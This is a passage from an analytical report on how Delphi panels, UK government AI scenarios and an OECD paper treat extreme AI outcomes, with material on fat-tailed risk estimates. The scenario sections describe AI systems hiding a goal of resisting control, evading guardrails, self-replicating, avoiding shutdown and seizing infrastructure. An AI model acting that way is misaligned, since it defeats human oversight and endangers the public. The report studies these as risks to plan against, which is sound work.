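With the geometric mean of odds, a change from 0.1% to 1% counts for about as much as a change from 1% to 9%. This makes sense if experts tend to be wrong by some multiple, and are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. But it gives a lot of influence to people who say something is almost impossible. In a panel of ten, one expert who changes their answer from one in a thousand to one in a million halves the combined odds, and an answer of exactly zero makes them zero whatever the others think.

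The best figure to use depends on why the experts disagree. The five low answers might come from five independent investigations, or from five people who read the same article. The two high answers might reflect inside knowledge or a habit of worrying. An organiser who wants to weigh the answers therefore needs the experts' reasons as well as their probabilities.

A range would help if it included the extreme answers, but the usual range covers only the middle half. Here that is 0.1% to 5%, so a reader who sees only that range can't tell that two out of ten experts gave 20% or more.

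Consensus thresholds can also remove the same two experts' answers. Seven of the ten experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or less, so organisers who require 70% agreement can report a consensus that it is very unlikely. If they require 80%, there is no consensus, and organisers who publish only agreed items will leave catastrophe out of the report altogether.

Suppose that in the next round the experts at 20% and 40% both come down to 5%. The mean falls from 6.75% to 1.75%, but the median and the middle half stay the same, so readers who see only those two would not know that anyone had changed their mind.

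### Argument or conformity?

Those two experts might have heard a good argument or felt foolish for being so far from everyone else. Delphi's designers hoped to encourage the former. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2015) lists the method's four components as anonymity, repeated rounds, a statistical summary and controlled feedback, and notes that private questionnaires may reduce social pressure. Gordon and Helmer did not think they had removed this pressure, and described the feedback as a milder, "anonymous social pressure".

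Delphi does fairly well on questions whose answers researchers can check. Collins reports in *Improving deliberation* that in 12 of 14 studies reviewed by Rowe and Wright, Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of answers from people who had not interacted. This may be partly because people who know the answer stick to it while others revise theirs. In early experiments at RAND, how far people moved between rounds depended on how far their first answer was from the group median, which suggests conformity, but also on how far it was from the true answer. To the extent that better-informed people move less, holdouts deserve extra attention.

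Agreement can also make a panel look better without improving its collective answer. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 20, and they answer 0, 10 and 20. If they all move to their average of 10, their average squared error falls from about 167 to 100. But the group's average is still 10, and the person who answered 20 has given up the correct answer.

The form of the question affects how much pressure a minority feels. *Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) examines groups whose members see only each other's votes. People in the majority have little reason to switch, so the minority does most of the switching, and the majority grows whether or not it is right. Numerical estimates carry more information, and earlier research found that social influence could improve them. If the ten experts voted on whether AI catastrophe is "likely", the vote would hide the difference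 between 0.1% and 20%, and seeing the result would push the few who voted yes towards no.

*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a laboratory experiment that resembles Delphi more closely. Participants answered multiple-choice questions over several rounds, saw only a summary of the group's answers, and had an incentive to admit when they did not know. They still influenced each other substantially, even on questions of pure logic. The group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly.

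That result matters for AI because nobody can tell in advance whether a question about catastrophe is tricky in this sense. On a general-knowledge question, some people know the answer and can reasonably be more confident, but no one has comparable knowledge of what superintelligence would do. An expert who refuses to move from 40% may understand something the others have missed, or may just be stubborn. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* (Winkler and Moser, 2016) covers both the bandwagon effect, which draws people towards the majority, and belief perseverance, which keeps them attached to an opinion after the evidence for it has gone.

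Catastrophes may also get low estimates because people don't want them to happen. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed data from six Delphi studies and found that participants gave undesirable developments lower probabilities than neutral ones, and desirable developments higher ones. The gap shrank over the rounds. Some of the gap could be realistic, since people try to prevent bad outcomes, but organisers still have reason to be suspicious when a panel quickly agrees that a disaster is improbable.

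The experiments therefore support using Delphi to improve ordinary estimates. They give much weaker support for treating outlying views as refuted when most of the panellists who held them change their answers. To draw that conclusion, an organiser would need to see which argument changed their minds.

### Panels that look for disagreement

Some versions of Delphi do not aim for consensus. Murray Turoff, an American computer scientist, proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 to bring out the strongest opposing views on a policy. Panellists rate each option separately on scales such as desirability and feasibility, and explain their ratings. This makes it harder to dismiss an option as unlikely because they dislike it, or the reverse.

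Gordon and Helmer had done something similar with their war prevention panel. Its members proposed 42 measures and rated them for desirability, effectiveness and the chance that governments would adopt them. The published table puts a frame around the ratings on which the panel largely agreed, so readers can see where it did not. It includes measures the panel considered improbable, which the rule for weapons would probably have removed.

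In a dissensus-based Delphi, the organisers study the disagreement. They may group panellists with similar answers, check whether people from industry and universities differ, and report each group's reasons. With the ten experts, they might describe five who consider catastrophe almost impossible, three who consider it a small but real risk and two who find it alarmingly likely. One drawback is that readers would still have to decide whom to believe.

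### What AI panels have asked

Delphi studies of AI long predate the current debate about catastrophe. Firschein (1973) surveyed AI experts about hypothetical products, including when prototypes and commercial versions would appear. Even a panel that answers such questions well may have no opportunity to mention an outcome that is not a product.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which researchers asked experts directly about catastrophe. The team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society.

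The organisers gave the panel 24 categories of risk from an existing MIT classification, so an unusual risk did not need a majority to get onto the list. The categories include discrimination, fraud and AI systems that pursue unintended goals, and the results cover all 24. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continue. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts all 24 above 5%.

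These figures look much higher than the 5% median for human extinction or similar disempowerment within a century in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, probably mainly because this study defines catastrophe more broadly. The researchers' summary, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes over a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. A costly enough wave of fraud could therefore qualify without killing anyone. The study kept catastrophe in its main results, but its headline figures do not separate human extinction from large financial losses caused by crime.

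A reader also can't easily combine the 18 figures into one overall risk. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 categories described the same event, the chance would be 10%. The categories surely overlap, since one cyberattack could involve misuse, weak security and a system that behaves unexpectedly, but the headline percentages don't show by how much. They also don't show how widely the 272 experts disagreed, and the ten-expert example suggests that disagreement could matter more than the average.

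The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, took AGI as the starting point for a Real-Time Delphi, a version in which participants can see the group's answers as they come in and change their own. *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports the results. According to the Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), the panel had 335 people from 65 countries, and the study produced 41 potential requirements for governing AGI and five models for an international body.

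Participants in this study were discussing how to govern AGI, so they could not exclude it by calling it implausible. This let them work in detail on an outcome that many panels would have set aside. However, the number of participants is not evidence that AGI is likely. People who consider it a fantasy had little reason to spend time on its regulation, and those who did take part were answering how to govern AGI, not how likely it is.

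## What have official studies of AI's future included and left out?

Official studies of AI's future now include AI that is much more capable than they did in 2023. British studies listed AI that outperforms human experts at almost everything as a possible shock in 2023, and included it in one of the five main scenarios by 2026. In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a paper that covers a wider range, from a complete halt in progress to superintelligence. These studies cover catastrophe much less. The British scenarios stop shortly before one might happen, and the OECD scenarios describe what AI can do, with little on what it might do to people.

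### A missing combination in the 2023 British scenarios

GO-Science wrote its first set of scenarios quickly, for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and acknowledged that it might have missed evidence or perspectives because of this. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed. The team started with 27 narrow uncertainties, such as whether AI systems could improve themselves, and grouped them into the five it used to build its 32 combinations.

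The experts also judged which end states fitted together best. They thought high capability went most naturally with weak safety, little global cooperation and control of access by big technology companies. They reasoned that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, that powerful AI could set off an arms race between countries, and that only large firms could afford the computing power and data such systems would probably need.

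None of the five final scenarios combines all four. The table compares the two most advanced scenarios from 2023 with the most advanced one from 2026. Higher scores mean more capable AI, more open access, better safety and more cooperation.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI (2023) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (2023) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
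| Take-Off (2026) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A department that tested its plans against very advanced AI in 2023 had two scenarios to work with. In one, anybody could download dangerous models. In the other, a company tightly controlled a system that had passed the agreed safety checks. Neither included a company or government racing ahead with an unsafe system that it kept to itself, which is roughly what happens in Take-Off.

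There may have been a good reason to leave this combination out. The experts had also linked weak safety with open access, and company control with more global cooperation, so some parts of the combination fitted together badly. GO-Science may have removed the combination as implausible, or the experts may have rejected it when they voted on the last 13. But the vote was meant to find scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", which didn't require keeping the most dangerous combination.

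### The ten wildcards

In 2023, GO-Science published ten wildcards, two for each critical uncertainty, and one of them was superintelligence. Several of the ten have at least a rough match in its 2026 main scenarios.

| Uncertainty | Wildcard in 2023 | Closest match in the 2026 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI exceeds all humans at all tasks | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (Take-Off) |
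| Capability | People use implants to enhance themselves | None |
| Access | A security breach makes a leading company's models public | None |
| Access | Patents and copyright slow AI down and raise its price | AI slows down, for other reasons (Slow Burn) |
| Safety | A movement campaigns to protect AI systems | Some people argue for AI rights (Take-Off) |
| Safety | AI aligned with human values exposes contradictions in them | None |
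| Use | People rely on AI for company and become less sociable | Many young people depend on AI companions (Slow Burn) |
| Use | Some people opt out of AI services | Public opposition deters some organisations from using AI (Slow Burn) |
| Cooperation | States compete over AI and disregard safety | An arms race pushes safety aside (Take-Off) |
| Cooperation | Technology companies become as influential as states | Two American companies dominate the market (Transformation Economy) |

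Some of these matches are loose, but they show how quickly judgements about what belongs in the main set can change. Dependence on AI companions was classed as a radical outcome in 2023, but by 2026 it was part of Slow Burn, the least disruptive of the five scenarios. The matches don't prove that the wildcards were likely, since a scenario isn't a prediction.

The two safety wildcards are mild. In one, people become attached to AI and form a protest movement to protect it. In the other, AI that its designers have successfully aligned with human values turns out to be indecisive. Neither involves AI escaping human control, so an official who used them as shocks would not be testing a policy against that outcome.

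Loss of control does come up in the main text, in the scenario Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge. Researchers in that scenario fear that the most capable system could get round its guardrails, improve its own code and start the uncontrolled development of a superintelligence. So a main scenario in 2023 included superintelligence, but only as something people worried about.

Expert disagreement doesn't explain why GO-Science included this fear but not the event. Experts disagreed about both superintelligence and the Knife's Edge scenario. GO-Science kept the scenario even though some experts thought a catastrophic outcome was implausible by 2030, while others thought the scenario was plausible enough to plan for.

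### What changed in 2026

The most advanced AI in the 2023 scenarios is close to the middle of the range in GO-Science's five 2026 scenarios. The 2023 capability scale stopped at "initial AGI". In two of the 2026 scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches an average human at most cognitive tasks, which is enough to count as AGI, although neither scenario has the highest capability score. Take-Off also has AGI, so three of the five scenarios reach it by 2030. The comparison between the two sets isn't exact, because the AGI in the 2023 scenarios could set its own goals, while the mid-range systems in the 2026 scenarios usually need people to give them general direction.

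Take-Off goes well beyond this. In it, AI systems take over much of AI research and help build their successors. From 2029, the best systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the American government and leading companies controls access to these systems, and China is close behind.

During training, the leading AI system picks up a goal of resisting human control and hides it well enough that its operators don't notice. Incidents look isolated, repairs seem to work, and the system's reasoning has become too opaque to check. Under pressure from the arms race, people dismiss the warning signs and give the system control of critical infrastructure. They still sign off on important decisions, but almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

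This is slightly less extreme than the 2023 wildcard, in which AI exceeded all humans at all tasks, but it is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. In 2023, GO-Science listed disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud and possible "new risks" among its key findings, and elsewhere reported that many experts saw few plausible routes to an existential catastrophe. But the 2026 findings include the possibility of existential harm if governments don't intervene.

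The new edition moves very advanced AI into the main set, but it has no wildcard lists and adds nothing more extreme. GO-Science still advises officials to test their plans against unlikely events with a large impact, but it gives only three examples. In one, safety checks agreed by governments and companies fail because nobody can test a general system in every use. In another, big technology companies fall behind a rival and don't catch up. The third, worldwide support for AI safety standards, is the only example of an event that nobody expects, and it would be a good outcome.

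The range became narrower at the lower end, and no scenario has AI plateau at its 2026 level. Even a score of 1 on the 1-to-5 capability scale means AI that is "substantially more capable" than the systems of 2026. In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028. By 2030, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, although it still struggles with open-ended work and original ideas.

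GO-Science explains this in an annex comparing the two editions, which describes AI as unlikely to "conclusively disappoint". It also lists as a key finding, without qualification, that AI capabilities will continue to increase. Both are judgements of probability, even though GO-Science put the likelihood of each scenario outside the scope of its work. The first may well be right, because companies could find new uses for existing models for years after the models stopped improving. But a reader can't tell whether GO-Science thinks a halt in AI progress has a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance.

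Bad economic outcomes are limited in a similar way. In Slow Burn, the AI market falls in 2028, many start-ups collapse and British business investment shrinks, but there is no recession and the market has mostly recovered by 2030. GO-Science argues that any downturn is unlikely to be as severe as the 2008 crash, because AI companies' valuations rest partly on real investment, much of it funded from past profits. A Treasury official who wanted to know how a much worse crash would affect tax revenue would have to write that scenario separately.

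GO-Science deliberately left benign futures out of its 2023 scenarios, but it added Augmented Growth in 2026 to give a more balanced picture. In that scenario, Britain's economy booms, unemployment stays stable, and allied countries agree on safety standards that mostly work.

### Catastrophe after 2030

The most dangerous British scenarios end in 2030, with the threat still growing. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, from the 2023 set, intelligence services discover that terrorists are using AI to develop biological weapons, and a successful attack seems "only a matter of time". In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, experts warn that existential risks could be near.

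Take-Off follows the same pattern. AI surpasses human experts in 2029, about a year before the main narrative stops. The worst possibilities are in a short section on the years to 2040. There, GO-Science suggests that the AI could resort to extreme measures to keep or gain power, such as disrupting national infrastructure or using its scientific abilities to cause harm. In the most extreme case, this could threaten human existence.

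In Open Frontier, one of the two 2026 scenarios with the least capable AI, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems before 2030 because of misaligned goals, sabotage or failures that spread between systems. Some of the rogue systems run huge numbers of copies of themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They cause serious service outages, but the country gets through them.

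The choice of time horizon can therefore exclude a catastrophe without anybody judging it implausible. For example, a team might study only the years up to 2030, which is reasonable given how fast AI is changing, and so leave out a disaster that would happen soon after.

This omission matters little to many officials. Those who want to prevent a catastrophe need to study the years before it, when there is still time to act, and Take-Off gives them ample material. They can ask who should have investigated the warning signs, or who had the authority to remove the system from critical infrastructure. But officials who plan for emergencies need to know how hospitals, food supplies and communications would hold up during the disaster itself, and neither British set has a scenario for that.

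### The OECD's four trajectories

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range by concentrating almost entirely on capability. It is an OECD working paper, so it doesn't represent the organisation's official view. It scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity and robotics, with 5 roughly equal to human performance. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

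There are four main trajectories:

- **Progress Stalls.** The best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They do some tasks that would take a person hours, but need detailed instructions and checking.
- **Progress Slows.** AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days.
- **Progress Continues.** AI completes many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, with only general direction.
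- **Progress Accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people on most or all cognitive abilities and pursues broad goals by itself.

Hobbs and colleagues set out evidence for and against their scenarios. Progress could stall if making models larger stopped improving them, if companies ran short of data, computing power or money, or if researchers had no important new ideas. They compare a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. The main evidence against a stall is that researchers have kept finding better algorithms, and will probably find at least a few more by 2030.

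Acceleration is plausible because AI already helps write software and improve the algorithms used to train new models. But AI may remain poor at the original thinking that research needs, or shortages of energy and computing power may limit progress however much AI helps.

This approach makes the extremes easier to discuss, because a reader who doubts that AI will surpass people can see which steps the scenario depends on and decide which to dispute. Hobbs and colleagues also allow for a stall that governments cause, deliberately or by accident. The British scenarios leave out new UK government policy so that departments can use them to test their own ideas.

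Superintelligence is "Variant H", the last of eight variations on the four trajectories. In it, AI scores above 5 on seven of the nine abilities and exactly 5 on the two physical ones. Hobbs and colleagues introduce this variant and the one before it, AGI, as "speculative", a label they don't use for variants such as simple AI agents or AI with a poor memory. Their description of superintelligence explains how such systems might come about and in what ways they could exceed people. It doesn't cover what would happen next, so readers learn that superintelligence is plausible but not whether it would be dangerous.

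Even so, Variant H is treated more seriously than the British wildcard was. The paper's main conclusion is that the evidence is too weak to discount any of the scenarios or variants, including Variant H.

### Extreme numbers at both ends

The OECD trajectories also include numerical estimates, based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete about half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to do it. For the trajectory in which progress stalls, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that AI would level off at double its current task length, or four hours for software tasks in 2030.

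AI had probably passed that figure by the time the paper came out. METR's estimate for February 2026, which GO-Science cites, was 12 hours. The two figures may be based on different sets of tasks. They also cover only software, so robots or social skills could still be close to their 2025 level. Progress could also stop later, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a possible plateau after rapid gains until 2027. But a stall at the level they described no longer looked possible for software four months after the cut-off date for their evidence.

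The upper end has a different problem. In Progress Continues, task length keeps doubling at its recent rate, about every seven months for software, and reaches 24 days by mid-2030. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling is 10% faster than the one before. If the first takes seven months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, the total time for any number of doublings is at most:

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

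According to this formula, task length becomes infinite in less than six years. The paper's evidence ends in October 2025, about 56 months before mid-2030. In that time, task length could double 15 times, from two hours to more than 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work.

Hobbs and colleagues report the 30-year figure only as "more than one month". That is sensible, because a small change in the assumptions would change the 30 years enormously, and nobody has tested AI on tasks anywhere near that long. But they use the same limit in both of their faster trajectories, so the entries for Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates are identical for mathematics and for using a computer, even though their assumptions lead to very different futures.

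### Two tests of plausibility

Superintelligence and a stall in AI progress both passed the OECD's test for plausibility, but neither was in the main set of scenarios from Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) in 2023. This is partly because GO-Science required that experts generally feel a scenario could happen, while the OECD paper, by Hobbs and colleagues, kept a scenario if the evidence was too weak to rule it out.

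Nine technical experts gave interviews for the OECD paper. They expected performance by 2030 to be in line with the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios. Some also considered superintelligence plausible by then, while others doubted that AI would reach human level even within decades. Some thought progress might halt. If scenarios had needed general agreement to be included, both extremes could easily have been left out, because only some of the experts considered each one plausible.

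A test based on general agreement can exclude an outcome because experts disagree strongly about it, even though their disagreement is a good reason to study it. A consensus threshold in a Delphi panel has the same weakness.

The OECD's test has the opposite weakness, because evidence rarely rules out something that has never happened. An outcome that can't be discounted might have a 20% chance or a one in 100,000 chance. Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities, so a hurried reader might treat the four trajectories as equally likely, which nothing in the paper supports. Their account of what the experts expected helps by showing where opinion is concentrated without removing the extremes, although "some experts" could mean two people or five.

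### The studies compared

The table includes a fourth exercise, in which the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 British scenarios for its own use.

| | GO-Science, 2023 set | GO-Science, 2026 set | Hobbs and colleagues, 2026 | Health department, using the 2026 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 2030 | 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 | 2030 | Longer than the original scenarios |
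| Highest capability in the main set | Initial AGI | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Equal to or better than people on most or all cognitive abilities | Same as the 2026 set |
| Superintelligence | Wildcard | Nearly reached in Take-Off | Variant H | Nearly reached in Take-Off |
| Catastrophe in the main set | Feared, but does not happen | Possible after 2030 | Not part of the trajectories | Not specified |
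| Stall included | No | No | Yes | No |
| Probabilities | None, but wildcards are "not likely" | None | None, but experts' expectations are described | None given |
| Main reason for leaving outcomes out | Unlikely by 2030, or unhelpful for testing policy | AI is unlikely to disappoint completely | The set is not meant to be exhaustive | How Britain uses advanced AI matters more than whether it will exist |

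These are only four exercises, and they are closely connected. Two come from the same office, and a third adapts its work. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's first author, was among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the 2026 British set. The OECD team interviewed an official from Britain's AI Security Institute, which worked with GO-Science on that set. It also interviewed Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks. GO-Science cites that review, and according to the OECD's web page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the paper contributed to its safety assessment. When these documents agree that AI might surpass people by 2030, they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

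These four exercises are also a poor guide to how often governments leave out advanced AI. All four are devoted to AI's future, and an office that commissions such a study already takes the subject seriously. Governments would be more likely to leave advanced AI out of a general study of the economy or national security, where AI might get a few paragraphs on productivity.

In less than three years, GO-Science moved very advanced AI from its wildcards to its main set of scenarios, while keeping broadly the same method and the same end date. AI systems had improved a great deal in that time, so the change was a reasonable response to new evidence. But a department still using the 2023 edition would have been working with an upper limit on AI capability that GO-Science no longer thought high enough.

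### How departments use the scenarios

Thirteen departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, took part in GO-Science's workshops for the new edition. GO-Science describes only one department's use of the scenarios in detail, the health department's exercise.

The department treated highly capable AI as a certainty. In its view, the important question for health and social care was how Britain would deploy, govern and benefit from such systems. It therefore chose the three scenarios with the most capable AI (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) and extended them further into the future, to test the health system under "more extreme but still plausible conditions". It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to check whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and revised them.

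The outcomes dropped in this case were the less advanced ones. Without Slow Burn, the department had no scenario in which public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare and the systems still need occasional human intervention. Without Open Frontier, it lost the scenario in which rogue AI causes service outages and hostile groups frequently disrupt critical infrastructure, both of which could directly affect hospitals.

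The department kept the Take-Off scenario but changed one of the uncertainties that make it alarming. GO-Science's "security" uncertainty covers whether AI will remain controllable and act as intended, and how far criminals and hostile states will exploit it. The department redefined it as whether governance frameworks can manage risk without making Britain less competitive. An AI that secretly resists control doesn't fit easily under that definition. The issue may have come up again in the interviews, but the change shows that people can keep an extreme scenario and still remove its most extreme feature when they adapt it.

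The published account describes the department's method but not its conclusions. It doesn't identify any policy, budget or emergency plan that changed because of the exercise, or any that officials kept because it held up in all three scenarios.

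## How much can leaving out the tail change a risk estimate?

Leaving out an outcome with a 3% chance can cut an estimate of expected loss by three quarters or barely change it, depending on how bad the outcome is. Nobody knows how quickly losses from AI become rarer as they get larger, so nobody knows how much of the expected loss lies in the tail. People who see an incomplete list of possible problems only partly allow for what is missing. However, an estimate that is far too low can still lead to the right decision.

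### A small example

Suppose a government plans to let an AI system help run the power grid. There is a 97% chance that the system's mistakes will cost £10 million, and a 3% chance of a failure that costs £1 billion. In millions of pounds, the expected loss is:

0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 9.7 + 30 = 39.7

An analyst who finds the big failure implausible might drop it and raise the probability of the other outcome to 100%. The expected loss is then £10 million, about a quarter of the correct figure. The analyst is unlikely to learn of the mistake from experience, because the system will cost £10 million 97 times out of 100.

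If the tail outcome has probability p and is R times as bad as the ordinary one, the correct estimate is 1 + p(R − 1) times the estimate that leaves out the tail. Here p is 0.03 and R is 100, so the correct estimate is 3.97 times as large. If the big failure were only twice as bad as the ordinary mistakes, leaving it out would lower the estimate by about 3%. An outcome with a 1 in 1,000 chance has to be about 1,000 times as bad as the ordinary one to double the estimate.

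An analyst can include the failure without knowing its exact probability. A guess of 1% would give £19.9 million, and a guess of 5% would give £59.5 million. Both estimates are poor, but they are closer to £39.7 million than the £10 million estimate that leaves the failure out.

### Fat tails

Real losses come in many sizes. A common way to model very unequal ones is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

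P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss and α, the tail exponent, sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. When α is 3, losses above £2 million are an eighth as common as losses above £1 million. When α is 1.1, they are almost half as common. Each doubling in size then nearly makes up for the fall in frequency, so huge losses contribute almost as much to the average as small ones do.

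For any α above 1, the worst fraction p of outcomes accounts for this share of the expected loss:

share = p^(1 − 1/α)

We derive this by finding the loss that only a fraction p of outcomes exceed, m × p^(−1/α), and dividing the expected loss from outcomes above that point by the total expected loss, αm/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the total is infinite.

The table compares three Pareto distributions with a normal distribution (a bell curve) that has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

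| Distribution of losses | Share of expected loss in the worst 1% | Share in the worst one in a million | Estimate without the worst 1%, compared with the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.4% | Under 0.001% | 99.6% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 5% | 0.01% | 96% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 22% | 1% | 79% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 66% | 28% | 35% |

With a normal distribution, an analyst can ignore the worst 1% of outcomes and still estimate the expected loss almost correctly. When α is 1.1, an analyst who leaves out only the worst one in a million outcomes misses more than a quarter of the expected loss. This distribution has a fat tail, meaning that very large outcomes are common enough to dominate the average.

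People's heights roughly follow a bell curve, but earthquake sizes do not. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* gives the example of the 2011 earthquake in Japan, which was six times larger than any previously measured there. If earthquakes were distributed like heights, that would have been like meeting a woman 20 feet tall.

### Why the shape of AI losses is unknown

Suppose someone collects records of 100 AI accidents that each cost at least £1 million, and finds that a Pareto distribution with α = 1.3 fits them best. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.13, so α could reasonably be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.55. The share of the expected loss that comes from the worst 1% of accidents is about 80% if α is 1.05 and about 20% if it is 1.55.

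That range assumes that the largest losses follow the same pattern as the small ones, which nobody can check. Most accidents on the list would be things like fraud, faulty software or bad medical advice. The escape of an AI system from human control would have different causes, and could be much more or less common than a curve fitted to these accidents implies. The distribution could also resemble the power grid example, with many ordinary losses and one enormous one, rather than a smooth curve.

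There are also reasons to expect a thinner tail. Governments might restrict AI after the first serious accident, which would make a much larger one less likely. Losses also have an upper limit, since AI cannot kill more than the whole population. A limit makes the tail matter less, but not necessarily by much. If α is 1.1 and losses can range from £1 million to £1 trillion, the worst 1% of losses still account for 54% of the expected loss, compared with 66% when there is no limit.

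### The dismal theorem

Economists have long debated this problem in climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that limited data cannot rule out a fat tail of bad outcomes, because extreme events rarely appear in the data. He showed that this uncertainty could dominate a cost-benefit analysis, a result he called the dismal theorem.

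Weitzman started from the usual assumption that an extra pound is worth more to people when they are poor. In his model, an extra pound in the future is worth C^(−η), where C is future consumption as a multiple of today's and η measures aversion to risk. When η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra pound worth four times as much. He asked how much an extra pound in the future is worth on average across all possible outcomes.

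If the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the average value of an extra pound is finite. An extra pound is extremely valuable in terrible outcomes, but as outcomes get worse, their probability falls faster than the pound's value rises.

In practice, analysts have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, so they must allow for the true spread being larger than their estimate. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution, which has a similar middle but a fatter tail. The probability of a terrible outcome then falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra pound rises exponentially. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so the average value of an extra pound is infinite. This is true for any finite amount of data.

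To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, below which society dies. He based this minimum on λ, a measure of how much people would pay to reduce the risk of destroying civilisation. If λ is 1,000, people need roughly 10% more consumption to accept a one in 10,000 risk. He proved that as λ grows without limit, so does the average value of an extra future pound, however many observations there are.

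Cutting off the tail therefore gets rid of the infinity without making the answer reliable, because the result depends on where the analyst cuts. A simple case in the paper has a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. With η at 2 and λ at 1,000, the utility of consuming C is 1,001 − 1/C, and the utility of death is zero:

- At today's consumption (C = 1), utility is 1,000.
- With a 0.5% risk of death, expected utility is 0.995 × 1,000 = 995.
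- Without the risk, utility is also 995 when C is one sixth.

So people would give up five sixths of their consumption, or 83%, to remove the risk. If λ is 100, Weitzman's rough figure for the value people put on their own lives, they would give up 33%. An analyst who left the catastrophe out would conclude that people should pay nothing.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among a few other disasters that might be as bad as catastrophic climate change, but he judged climate change more worrying, partly on intuition. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know a lot about their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. By contrast, we have no past cases of superintelligence and no well-tested theory that would let us put a limit on the damage it could do.

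### The case against the theorem

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepted that tails can matter a great deal but argued that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that people would pay almost anything to avoid even a minuscule chance of zero consumption. A society with Weitzman's basic utility function would pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Weitzman's minimum level of consumption avoids this result, but only by making the answer depend on λ.

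A fat tail is also not enough by itself. It has to be fat enough, compared with people's aversion to risk, to make the average infinite. Nordhaus looked for such a tail in the economic history of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods, most of the worst of which came from wars and swings in commodity prices. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for falls of more than 15%. Even with an exponent of 3, he calculated, risk aversion would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, while Weitzman considered 2 plausible. (The threshold is 3 for the average value of an extra pound, which is what Weitzman used, and 4 for average utility.)

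The margin is narrower for the worst disasters. For falls of more than 70%, the exponent was only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75 that Nordhaus thought was probably too small. An exponent of 2 is only about half a standard error below that estimate. These disasters also happened in single countries while the rest of the world could still trade and send aid, so they may be a poor guide to a disaster that affects every country at once.

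The two economists also disagreed about how hot the planet might get. Weitzman combined 22 studies and assumed a 5% chance that temperatures would eventually rise by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Nordhaus objected to how Weitzman combined the studies, and used Antarctic ice cores to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would not raise temperatures by more than about 12°C. Weitzman had already argued that even with such a limit, the damage from such high temperatures would be almost completely uncertain. For AI, nobody has evidence comparable to the ice cores for setting an upper limit.

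Nordhaus suggested a way to test whether a tail matters, using building rules near an earthquake fault as an example. Suppose planners consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and decide that buildings must be 100 metres from the fault. They repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance hardly changes, they can ignore the tail. If it changes a lot but eventually settles, the tail matters but they can still find a best distance. He called this "weak tail dominance". If the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best distance. This is "strong tail dominance", the situation in the dismal theorem.

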